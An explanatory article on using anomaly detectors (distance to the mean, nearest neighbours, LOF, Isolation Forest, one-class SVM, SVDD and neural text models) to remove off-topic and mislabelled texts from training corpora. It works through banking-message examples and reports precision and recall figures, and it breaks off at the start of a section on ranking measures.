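# Filtering off-topic and mislabelled text from training corpora with anomaly detectors

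## Off-topic, mislabelled and unusual texts: what a filter has to tell apart

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a collection that do not resemble the rest. It can be used to clean a training corpus, the collection of texts from which a language model or text classifier learns. An anomaly detector, also called an outlier detector, gives each document an anomaly score, which is higher the more the document differs from most of the others. Whoever prepares the corpus then deletes the high-scoring documents, or reads them before deciding which to delete, and trains the model on what is left.

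Anomaly detectors are appealing partly because nobody has to describe the unwanted text in advance. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, explain that labelled examples of abnormal items often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover every kind of abnormality. Most methods therefore model what is normal and look for departures from it. But unusual text can be good data, such as a customer message written in Scots or a request for a service that hardly anyone uses.

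### Three kinds of document

A bank might keep the messages its customers type into a chat window and file each one by type of request, such as lost card, failed transfer or account balance. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released a corpus of this kind, BANKING77, in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. It holds 13,083 customer queries under 77 requests and is used to train classifiers that recognise what a customer is asking for in a new message.

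An off-topic document falls outside the subject, language or kind of text that the corpus is meant to contain. "Did anyone catch the match last night?" is off-topic among bank messages but would be fine in a corpus of small talk, so the purpose of the corpus matters as much as the text. Off-topic material can make up most of a dataset. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) describes a set of banking dialogues in which 2,325 utterances, 63% of the total, were everyday conversation unrelated to banking.

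A mislabelled document has the wrong recorded class, though it may well belong in the corpus. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) found a reasonable bank message, "how many days processing new card?", under the label for contactless payments that do not work.

A rare valid document is correct and relevant but unlike most of the corpus. Most Americans who want their bank's routing number, the code that identifies a bank in a transfer, ask for it by that name. Someone who types "what is the correct ABA?" wants the same number but uses the initials of the American Bankers Association, which devised the codes. The example comes from messages that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems*, collected from paid volunteers. The request itself can also be rare. In the dialogues with 63% everyday chat,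 243 messages asked for an account balance and three asked about a credit score.

Off-topic documents should be removed. Mislabelled documents should get the correct label, or be removed if nobody has time to relabel them. Rare valid documents should stay. The corpus has only three credit-score messages, so deleting them would leave no examples of that request.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their definitions suggest. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) separates incorrect labels, where a document has one true label but was given another, from inconsistent ones, where more than one label would be acceptable and annotators chose differently for similar items. BANKING77 has many inconsistent labels. For example, two questions about how long a new card takes to arrive have different labels, one for card arrival and one for delivery estimates.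 An anomaly detector will probably miss such pairs, because each question closely resembles many others in its own class.

### Why errors and rare valid texts score alike

Larson and colleagues, who were building dialogue systems at the company Clinc, split outliers into errors and "unique" samples. Errors are sentences that aren't valid examples of their labelled class, whether off-topic or mislabelled, and they harm the trained model. Unique samples are rare but valid texts that differ in structure or content from most of the data, and keeping them makes the model more robust.

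Faulty texts and valid but unusual ones can both get high anomaly scores, because the score measures how far a text is from the typical one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Larson and colleagues compute the embedding of every message in a class, average them to find the middle of the class, and use each message's distance from the middle as its anomaly score. In the class of people ordering more checks, a typical message is "i need to order more checks". The volunteers also produced "Could you rush me some more checks? I'm nearly out.", which is valid, and "No checkbox, more?", which is garbled. Both are worded very differently from the typical message, and both turned up as outliers.

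A distance measures how far a point lies from the middle of the data, but not in which direction. Even with the direction, a filter could not identify which departures are faults, because that depends on what the bank wants the corpus for, and the coordinates don't contain that information.

The problem also arises outside text. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a collection of cats, in which a dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unlikely but genuine cat. Some authors use separate words for the two, but the methods for finding them are essentially the same. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with photographs, using the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions during training as the score. Uncertainty falls steadily for most correctly labelled images and stays high for mislabelled ones,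 but it can also stay high for images that are correctly labelled but hard to classify. The paper adds a second signal to address this.

A filter based on word frequencies might remove a valid technical paper because it is full of rare terms. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested this by inserting made-up rare terms into 1,000 ordinary passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter removed around 10% of the passages only once each had about seven insertions. This is reassuring about plain prose with a few strange words, but the test didn't cover texts that are unusual throughout, such as poems or writing in dialect.

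A text's anomaly score also depends on which texts it is compared with. The message about processing a new card is ordinary for a bank customer, so its score will be low across the whole corpus. It stands out only among messages about contactless payments, so Larson and colleagues run their detector on one class at a time. You, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly-Injected Deep Support Vector Data Description for Text Outlier Detection*, likewise treat irrelevant sentences and mislabelled text as separate tasks. For the first task, they hid Wikipedia sentences among film reviews.

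### What counts as normal

Averaging a class is the simplest way to define its normal members. A more elaborate approach, the one-class method, learns a boundary around a single class of normal items without any abnormal examples, and anything outside the boundary is suspect. The usual assumption is that the training items are clean, but a corpus that needs cleaning contains items that are not.

The contamination rate is the share of the corpus that is off-topic or mislabelled. Contamination shifts a detector's estimate of what is normal because, as You and colleagues write, a simple average can "drag the center towards the anomaly". Knowing the rate would tell a practitioner roughly how many documents to remove, but Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe it as typically unknown and criticise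 existing remedies for needing it as an input. They cite a survey of 57 language and image datasets from a standard benchmark, in which the median share of anomalies was 5% and nearly 70% of the datasets had less than 10%.

Those benchmark figures may not hold for corpora like the banking dialogues, which are 63% everyday chat. When most of a corpus is off-topic, a detector that measures departure from the bulk of the corpus may well give its highest scores to the messages worth keeping. One solution is to define normal by a reference set, a small collection of documents that somebody has checked and found good, instead of by the corpus itself.

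### Where the idea came from

Anomaly detection has been used to find mistakes in text corpora since at least 2000, when Eskin's *Detecting Errors within a Corpus using Anomaly Detection* applied it to the Penn Treebank. The corpus was about 1.25 million words from *Wall Street Journal* articles, tagged by hand for part of speech. The method tested individual tagged words rather than whole documents.

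Eskin assumed that an annotator usually writes the correct tag but occasionally picks one at random. A statistical model estimated each tag's probability, given the word and the tags on either side. If moving a tag from the normal set to the anomalous set raised the likelihood of the whole dataset by enough, the method moved it and re-estimated the model without it. One tag it caught marked "the" as a noun, to which the model gave a probability of 0.000035.

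Researchers other than Eskin then judged a random 100 anomalies from each thousand of the top four thousand. Excluding cases where they were unsure, 69% of the sample from the first thousand were real errors. The figures for the next three thousands were 40%, 20% and 45%, and the overall figure was 44%. The rise in the last thousand may be due to the small samples. Errors were most common in the first thousand, but even there about three in ten of the flagged tags were correct. Eskin also recognised that the detector can miss errors when annotators disagree about a tag throughout a corpus, because the wrong choice is then too common to be an anomaly.

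In *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, Manevitz and Yousef (2001) applied one-class methods to whole documents. A support vector machine (SVM) ordinarily learns a boundary between two groups from examples of both, but the one-class version needs examples of only one. On a standard set of Reuters documents, one form of the one-class SVM beat every other one-class method they tried except a neural network, which did about as well. They also found the one-class SVM sensitive, in ways they could not explain, to how they had turned the documents into numbers.

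*One-class document classification via Neural Networks*, a follow-up, gives the motive as finding internet pages that match a person's interests when the only examples are pages the person likes. The aim was not to clean corpora, but the same boundary can be used to discard text that lies outside it.

### The procedure in outline

Present-day filters differ in their parts, but most of them fit one sequence.

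1. Represent. Turn each document into an embedding or some other list of numbers.
2. Score. Run the detector over the whole corpus to find off-topic documents, or over one class at a time to find mislabelled ones.
3. Rank the documents by score, the most unusual first.
4. Choose a cut-off, which is the score, or the share of the ranked list, beyond which documents are candidates for removal. Some methods skip this and return a plain yes or no for each document; Klie and colleagues call those "flaggers" and the others "scorers".
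5. Check a sample. Someone reads documents from above the cut-off and counts how many are really faulty, as Eskin's judges did. Larson and colleagues fold this into the choice of cut-off, letting the reader go down the list until errors become scarce.
6. Remove the faulty documents, or relabel those that are only in the wrong class.
7. Retrain the model on the corpus that remains.
8. Compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

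The fifth step gives rare valid documents their best chance of being kept, because a reader can recognise "ABA" as a routing number. Skipping that step in effect treats unusual documents as wrong.

Ying and Thomas removed 1,428 of the 10,003 training messages in BANKING77 after two automatic checks marked them as possible label errors, and their classifier's accuracy rose from 0.882 to 0.924. The checks compared labels with a classifier's predictions and with the labels of near-identical messages, so they were not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Some of the gain may come from an easier test, because Ying and Thomas measured accuracy by cross-validation, which tests a classifier on held-out parts of the same data. Removing the doubtful messages therefore removed them from the test as well. They also did not train a random-removal control, a model built after deleting the same number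 of messages at random, which would have shown the effect of shrinking the corpus alone.

Even a sound comparison may not hold for another corpus. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) covers two ways of filtering suspected label errors from three Russian-language corpora of 2,300 to 49,000 training examples. The benefit of filtering depended substantially on the corpus's size and initial label noise.

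### An invented corpus

In a real corpus, nobody has a full list of the faulty documents, so it is hard to see what a given cut-off does. This example therefore uses an invented corpus. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customer messages, each filed under one request, and someone has read them all and found the following.

| Kind of message | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and valid | 9,400 | "I've lost my card", under lost card |
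| Rare and valid | 300 | "what is the correct ABA?", under routing number |
| Off-topic | 200 | "Did anyone catch the match last night?", under any request |
| Mislabelled | 100 | "I've lost my card", under failed transfer |

Some of the 300 rare valid messages come from customers who write in a regional dialect or a second language, and others contain requests that the bank receives only a few times a year.

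## How an anomaly detector scores a document

Once the bank's 10,000 messages have embeddings, each message is a point. Anomaly detectors differ mainly in what they compare that point with, which may be the middle of the data, the point's closest neighbours or a boundary around the bulk of the data. The choice matters because one detector can rank a point as the most unusual while another ranks it among the most ordinary.

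Eleven points on a line can show this. Seven, at the whole numbers from 0 to 6, are ordinary messages. One is alone at 12, and three are grouped at 20, 21 and 22. The group of three could be a valid minority, such as the few customers who ask about a credit score, or a batch of football chat that got into the file by mistake.

### Distance to the mean

The simplest detector is the distance from the average that Larson and colleagues used:

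$$s(x)=\lVert x-\mu\rVert,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the embeddings, $\mu$ is their mean and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The eleven points add up to 96, so their mean is 8.73. The group gets the three highest scores (11.27, 12.27 and 13.27). The lone point scores 3.27, and only the point at 6 scores lower. This happens because the mean falls in the gap between the two groups, so a stray point near it looks typical.

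This detector assumes that normal documents form one roughly round cloud. That assumption is plausible when all the messages contain the same request, but much less so for a corpus with 77 kinds of request, where the average may not resemble any message. The detector needs very little computation (two passes through the data) and has nothing to tune. Replacing the mean with the median, the middle value, makes it less sensitive to distant points. For the points on the line, the median is 5, so the lone point scores 7, more than any of the seven ordinary points.

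### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Another detector measures how far a point is from its $k$-th closest neighbour, for some small whole number $k$:

$$s_k(x)=\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the other points. Take $k=2$. The two closest neighbours of the lone point are at 6 and 5, so it scores 7. Every other point scores 1 or 2, including the three at 20 to 22, which have one another as neighbours. The detector flags the lone point and passes the group.

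With $k=3$ the group no longer passes. The third-closest neighbour of the point at 20 is the lone point, eight units away, and the three members score 8, 9 and 10 against the lone point's 8. A small, remote group therefore passes only if it has more than $k$ members. Suppose the bank sets $k=5$. Its three credit-score messages score high, while twenty copies of the same misplaced football joke score almost zero, which is the opposite of what the bank would want. Raising $k$ to 20 would catch the jokes, but it would also catch every isolated request that has twenty messages or fewer.

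This approach assumes that good documents are closer to their neighbours than bad ones are. Repeated text breaks this assumption most easily, because even a bad page has neighbours at distance zero if it has been copied fifty times. It therefore helps to remove duplicates first.

Comparing every pair among 10,000 messages requires about 50 million distance calculations, and a million documents would require 500 billion. Search indexes that find approximate neighbours reduce this number considerably. The method is simple but works well on text. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), a comparison of detectors on embeddings, nearest-neighbour methods were the more robust ones at default settings.

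### Local Outlier Factor

The same distance between documents can be normal in one part of a corpus and unusual in another. Messages about lost cards may be nearly identical, so their points cluster together, while complaints vary in wording and spread out. A message just outside the lost-card cluster may be odd even though it is closer to its neighbours than two ordinary complaints are to each other.

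*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) constructs an example with 400 loosely spaced points, 100 tightly spaced ones and a stray just outside the tight group. If the stray is closer to the tight group than the loose points usually are to each other, any single distance threshold that flags the stray also flags the loose group. To solve this, the paper's Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are.

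1. For a point $p$ and one of its $k$ nearest neighbours $o$, take the distance between them, or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour if that is larger: $\text{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{d_k(o),\lVert p-o\rVert\}$. This evens out random variation among points that are very close together.
2. Average these values over the set $N_k(p)$ of $p$'s neighbours and invert the result to get a local density: $\text{lrd}_k(p)=1\Big/\Big(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\text{reach}_k(p,o)\Big)$.
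3. Divide the neighbours' densities by the point's own and average:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

A value near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. On the line with $k=2$, the lone point's reach values are 6 and 7, so its density is 1/6.5, or 0.154. Its neighbours at 5 and 6 each have a density of 0.667. The LOF is 0.667/0.154, about 4.3. All the other points have values between 0.8 and 1.4.

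Breunig and colleagues also tried the method on players in the German football league of 1998/99. The third-strongest outlier was Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who took his team's penalties and scored seven goals. He was the only goalkeeper to score. A local detector can find him, but a global one would miss him because seven goals would be ordinary for a forward. His record was correct, so he is also an example of a rare valid item with a high score.

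LOF can also miss a small group of outliers when $k$ is too small. On the line, the group at 20 to 22 has an LOF of about 1.1 at $k=3$ and about 2.0 at $k=4$. Breunig and colleagues built a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stood out for $k$ between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 only from $k=45$. They recommend computing LOF over a range of $k$ and ranking each item by its highest value. The lower end of the range should be at least 10, and 10 to 20 worked for most of their datasets. The upper end should be the largest number of similar items that the analyst would still want to treat as outliers. For a text corpus, this means deciding in advance how many documents in a dialect, or examples of a rare request, are enough to count as normal.

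Most of LOF's computation is nearest-neighbour search. The search index that Breunig and colleagues used kept the running time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset in 2 and 5 dimensions, but it lost much of its advantage in 10 and 20, and embeddings have hundreds. The formula also fails when a document has at least $k$ exact duplicates, because its density is then infinite.

### Isolation Forest

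Isolation Forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, cuts the feature space at random and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate a point, without measuring distances. Unusual points tend to need few cuts. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a variant, describes the basic algorithm as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the documents. The usual size is 256.
2. Pick one coordinate at random, and a cut value at random between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the subsample.
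3. Separate the points below the cut from those above it, and repeat step 2 within each part.
4. Stop when a point is alone, when the remaining points are identical, or when the tree of cuts reaches a maximum depth.
5. Grow many such trees (100 is a common number) and average the number of cuts, $h$, between the top of each tree and the document.

The score compares that average with $c(n)$, the average depth to expect in a random tree built from $n$ points:

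$$s(x)=2^{-h(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\big(\ln(n-1)+0.5772\big)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

For $n=256$, $c$ is about 10.24. A document that takes 5 cuts on average gets $2^{-5/10.24}$, or 0.71, and one that takes 12 gets 0.44. A document of exactly average depth gets 0.5. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives the usual reading, that scores close to 1 suggest an anomaly and scores well below 0.5 a normal item. (Twelve cuts may seem impossible, since a tree on 256 points normally stops at depth 8. If several points are still together at that depth, the algorithm adds the expected depth of the cuts it skipped. For eleven points that is about 3.9.)

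On the line, Isolation Forest's first cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 22. The gaps on either side of the lone point cover 14 of those 22 units, so the first cut falls next to it 64% of the time. If each tree uses all eleven points and runs until every point is alone, the lone point takes 2.9 cuts on average to isolate. The point at 22 takes 3.0, because a single cut can isolate a point at the end of the line. Isolation Forest narrowly ranks the lone point as the most anomalous, and its scores for the group lie between those of the mean and those of the nearest-neighbour method.

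| Point | Distance to mean | Distance to 2nd neighbour | LOF, $k=2$ | Average cuts (fewer = more unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.73 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.73 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 2.73 | 2 | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 3.27 | 7 | 4.33 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 11.27 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| 21 | 12.27 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| 22 | 13.27 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.0 |

*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) supports the method's reputation with a proof that it is effective at detecting points that are geometrically isolated within a finite sample. Errors in a tight batch are not isolated in this sense.

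Isolation Forest has few settings, chiefly the subsample size and the number of trees, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of documents. Its weakness on text is probably that step 2 uses only one coordinate. The topic of a message is usually spread over many coordinates of its embedding, so an off-topic message need not be extreme on any one of them. In one test by You and colleagues, with sports headlines as the normal class and other news as anomalies, Isolation Forest did no better than guessing, even after training on clean data.

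### One-class SVM and SVDD

A one-class SVM scores a document by how far it lies outside the boundary of the normal class. It finds that boundary by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

In this formula, $\phi(x_i)$ is document $i$ mapped into another space, $w$ is a direction in that space, and $\rho$ is a threshold. The inner product $\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle$ should be at least $\rho$, but document $i$ may fall short by $\xi_i$, with a penalty. The anomaly score of a document $x$ is $\rho-\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$, which is positive outside the boundary.

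The two settings that matter are $\nu$ and the kernel. $\nu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the share of training documents that may fall outside the boundary, so choosing it amounts to guessing the contamination rate. The kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two documents and is used in place of the transformation $\phi$. A common choice is $K(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$. With a large $\gamma$, only very close documents count as similar, and the boundary can split into separate regions, one around 0 to 6 and another around 20 to 22. With a small $\gamma$, it becomes a single smooth shape around everything.

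Support vector data description (SVDD), from Tax and Duin in 2004, fits the smallest ball that contains most of the data:

$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\ R^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge0$$

Here $c$ is the centre, $R$ is the radius and $C$ is the penalty for leaving a document outside. A document's score is its distance from the centre. For the eleven points on the line, without a kernel and with no points left outside, the smallest ball runs from 0 to 22 with its centre at 11, so the lone point at 12 is scored as the most normal.

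Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues note in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* that the two methods coincide when the kernel is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The researchers used the one-class SVM as a baseline, trained it with four values of $\nu$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and reported the best result each time. This favours the baseline, and somebody cleaning a corpus couldn't choose $\nu$ the same way because they would have no labels.

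Training takes longer as the corpus grows. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, fitted detectors to sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed. They limited the one-class SVM, LOF and nearest-neighbour detectors to 50,000 readings each to limit computation. The SVM took 17 seconds to train, LOF 37 and the nearest-neighbour detector 264. Isolation Forest took 4.5 seconds on the full pool of about 277,000 readings.

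### Neural one-class models for text

The detectors so far take the embeddings as given. Neural one-class models also learn how to represent the documents, so that normal ones end up close together. Deep SVDD trains a network $\phi$ with weights $W$ to bring the training items near a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac1n\sum_i\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\lVert W^l\rVert_F^2$$

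The second term keeps the weights of each layer $l$ small. The score is again the distance to the centre. The network can collapse by sending every document, good or bad, to the same point, which gives a perfect training result. You et al. showed that this happens to a simple one-layer network if it can also choose the centre, because its weights shrink to zero. They also found that Deep SVDD is very sensitive to the centre and performs clearly worse when they set it at random.

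Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), the method that Ruff and colleagues proposed, starts from embeddings of individual words and allows for several kinds of normal text. It learns a handful of context vectors (3, 5 or 10 in their experiments), each standing for a common theme. For each context $k$, the network decides how much weight to give each word of the document and computes a weighted average, $m_k$. The score is the average cosine distance between these summaries and their context vectors:

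$$s(x)=\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(c_k,m_k(x))\big)$$

where $r$ is the number of contexts and $c_k$ is the context vector. Training brings the summaries close to the context vectors, while a penalty pushes the context vectors apart so that they cover different themes. On film reviews one context collected words of praise, another words of contempt, and a third words such as "plot" and "characters". A user can therefore see which theme a document fails to match. The word embeddings are fixed, which makes collapse unlikely, though it could still occur if some word appeared in the same position in every training text. There is more to tune than in the older methods, including the number of contexts, the strength of the penalty and the schedule by which training comes to favour the closest context.

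DATE, which Manolache, Brad and Burceanu introduced in 2021, replaces some words in normal text, following one of a fixed set of patterns, and trains a language model to identify the replaced words and the pattern. To score a new document, DATE leaves the text unaltered and uses the model to classify each word as original or replaced. The model misclassifies more of the original words when the text is unlike its training text, which raises the document's anomaly score.

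Deep detectors may no longer be worth their extra complexity. Xiao (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, found that they had no advantage over nearest neighbours or a one-class SVM when all the methods used embeddings from large language models.

### Fitting a detector on the corpus it has to clean

When only the uncleaned corpus is available, its errors influence what the detector treats as normal, which can cause two kinds of problem.

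Masking happens when errors that lie close together make one another look normal. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) describe it as outliers being hidden when they cluster, in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, a study of how detectors treat different groups of people. If the three points at 20 to 22 are football chat, the second-nearest-neighbour distance misses all of them, because each has the other two close by.

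In swamping, errors distort the detector's estimate of what is normal so much that good documents look anomalous. The seven ordinary points have a mean of 3. If a point's score is its distance from the mean, the good message at 0 scores 3 and the stray at 12 scores 9. Adding the other four points moves the mean to 8.73, so the good message now scores 8.73 and the stray only 3.27.

Removing the highest scorers and fitting again can undo swamping. Dropping the three points at 20 to 22 moves the mean to 4.1, and the lone point then has the highest score. Subsampling helps against masking, which is one reason Isolation Forest uses it. If the 200 off-topic messages in the bank's corpus were all football chat, a random 256 of the 10,000 messages would contain about five of them, and five similar messages look much less like a normal cluster than 200 do.

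How much contamination hurts depends on the detector. You et al. mixed Wikipedia sentences into 9,849 sentences from film reviews, in amounts from 0% to 8% of that number, and measured how well each detector then found Wikipedia sentences in a separate test set. They reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, for which guessing gives 50%. As contamination rose from 0% to 8%, AUROC fell from 86.6% to 85.9% for distance to the mean and from 91.2% to 88.8% for Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD's average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the ranked list, fell more, from 46% to 34%.

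The mean is stable here because contamination at that level can move it only about 7% of the way towards the Wikipedia text. In the banking dialogues that were 63% everyday chat, the mean moves 63% of the way towards the chat.

Contamination reduced LOF's accuracy more. With sports headlines as the normal text and other headlines as contamination, its AUROC dropped from 70.8% on clean training data to 58.6% when 8% of the training data was contamination. On the concluding sentences of medical abstracts, it dropped from 74.3% to 59.7%, while the AUROC of distance to the mean barely changed (71.4% to 70.8%). On the headlines, though, distance to the mean was at chance level even with clean training data, so it had little accuracy to lose. Stability under contamination is therefore not enough reason to choose a detector.

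Ozbek and colleagues found a much sharper contrast in their water-treatment data. They trained eleven detectors on readings from normal operation, then again with 1% to 10% attack readings added. They reported F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings cut LOF's F1 from 0.88 to 0.40 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to 0.34. In the worst case, these two detectors each lost about 0.65. The one-class SVM lost at most 0.07 and Isolation Forest lost nothing, although Isolation Forest had only reached 0.73 on clean data.

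Masking explains the collapse, since a few attack readings in the training data are enough to give every later attack a close neighbour. The damage would probably be smaller for varied errors in text. Sensor readings taken seconds apart are nearly identical, and the random split that Ozbek and colleagues used can put one in the training data and the next in the test data. Spam generated from a template is the closest equivalent in a text corpus.

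Removing anomalies from the training data has had a large but uneven effect on detectors for software logs, which are a loose kind of text. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, ran four fast detectors on seven collections of logs, after ruling out LOF and the one-class SVM as too slow. The average AUROC was 0.54 with anomalies left in the training data and 0.70 with them removed. Part of that gap comes from one detector that only counts words absent from the training data, so it cannot work if those data already contain the anomalies' words. The worst results came from the Spirit collection, where two-thirds of the lines were anomalous. Detectors trained on it without cleaning generally did worse than chance, as one would expect when anomalies are the majority.

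On another collection, HDFS, removing the anomalies from the training data made the results worse. Anomalies there are rare enough for detectors to find them by their rarity, so leaving them in did little harm. Nyyssölä and colleagues suspect that their detectors handle unfamiliar words badly, and these become more common once the anomalies are gone. Yet *ContraLog* (2026), which trains a neural model on the same logs, reports moderate losses with up to 2% contamination and a fall in F1 to 62% at 5%. The harm from contamination can therefore depend on the detector as well as the corpus. Patra and Ben Taieb note that studies of contamination typically stop at 20%, so published figures may not cover dirtier corpora.

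Pantin and Marsala (2024), in *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, point out that the neural text models CVDD and DATE were both trained on normal text only. The published scores for these models therefore apply when somebody has already cleaned at least part of the corpus.

### Fitting on a clean reference set

The alternative is to fit the detector on a reference set and then score the whole corpus against it. On the line, suppose the reference set is the seven points from 0 to 6. The lone point still has a second-nearest-neighbour distance of 7, but the three points at 20 to 22 now have distances of 15, 16 and 17, because they no longer count as one another's neighbours. These higher scores are correct if the three points are off-topic text, such as football chat.

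If they are credit-score messages, the reference set has made the detector much worse. A detector fitted on the whole corpus would have passed them, but the new one gives them the highest scores. Adding one example to the reference set doesn't fix this. With the point at 22 added, the second-nearest reference point to 20 is still the one at 6, so the score of 20 is 14. It drops to 2 only when both 21 and 22 are in the set. In general, each valid kind of text needs at least $k$ examples in the reference set.

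A random sample is unlikely to include every rare kind of valid text. Suppose the bank draws 500 of its 10,000 messages, reads them and removes the 15 or so that are faulty. A request that occurs three times in the whole corpus has about a 14% chance of appearing in the sample. About 15 of the 300 rare valid messages would be in it, spread over many kinds. Whoever builds the reference set therefore has to search for rare kinds of valid text and add them deliberately, and can only add the kinds they know about.

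Known errors are useful too. You and colleagues altered SVDD so that each labelled error counts negatively when the method computes the centre:

$$c=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a normal document and −1 for an error. On the line, deleting the point at 22 would move the mean from 8.73 to 7.40. Labelling it as an error moves it to 5.78, further away from the bad region. In the film-review test, this version improved as the contamination grew, from an AUROC of 89.1% with no labelled errors to 92.2% with 8%. The errors in the test came from the same source as the labelled ones, however, so the gain could be smaller against errors of a new kind.

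*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tries to clean unlabelled data before a detector is fitted. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item and then tries to rebuild it, and tracks how closely each rebuilt item matches the original during the early stages of training. Anomalies tend to fall in sparse regions of the space these measurements form, and the method removes every suspected anomaly before any other detector is fitted. It doesn't need to know the contamination rate, but it assumes that anomalies are sparse, so a large batch of similar errors could well remain in the data.

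Removing a valid document at this stage does little harm, because it is dropped only from the data used to fit the detector. It stays in the corpus, and the fitted detector scores it with the rest.

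## Choosing how much to remove and measuring the result

A detector's output is a ranked list, and somebody still has to decide how far down it to delete. Suppose that, in the invented corpus, the bank removes the 500 messages with the highest anomaly scores, with this result:

| Kind of message | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and valid | 9,400 | 150 | 9,250 |
| Rare and valid | 300 | 180 | 120 |
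| Off-topic | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Mislabelled | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

### Measures at one cut-off

Precision is the share of removed documents that are faulty, meaning off-topic or mislabelled. Recall is the share of faulty documents that the filter removed.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{150+20}{500}=34\%\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{150+20}{200+100}=57\%$$

Precision matters most to whoever has to read the removed messages, since two out of three are fine, while recall matters to whoever trains a model on the rest. Recall is worth calculating separately for each kind of fault. Here it is 75% for off-topic messages but only 20% for mislabelled ones, because a message such as "I've lost my card" looks normal in a bank corpus whatever its label. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.43.

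Accuracy is the share of the 10,000 decisions to remove or keep a message that were right. The filter correctly removed 170 faulty messages and kept 9,370 valid ones, so its accuracy is 95.4%. Removing nothing would give 97% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge a filter when nearly all the documents are valid.

The false removal rate is the share of valid documents that the filter removes. It is 3.4% overall (330 of 9,700), but 1.6% for ordinary messages (150 of 9,400) and 60% for rare valid ones (180 of 300). Ordinary messages make up 97% of the valid documents, so a filter can delete most of a small group with little effect on the overall rate.

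### How precision depends on the contamination rate

Precision depends on the corpus as well as on the detector. If $\pi$ is the contamination rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false removal rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

For the bank, $\pi$ is 0.03, so the formula gives $0.017/(0.017+0.033)$, or 34%. Now suppose that only 1% of the messages are faulty and that $R$ and $F$ stay the same. The filter removes 57 of the 100 faulty messages along with 337 valid ones, and precision falls to about 14%. At 10% contamination it would be 65%. A precision figure from somebody else's corpus therefore says little about one's own unless the contamination rates are similar. (Even then $R$ and $F$ may differ, since contamination also affects how well a detector works.)

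### Measures of the whole ranking

Precision and recall require a cut-off. To compare two detectors before choosing one, researchers usually measure the ranking itself.

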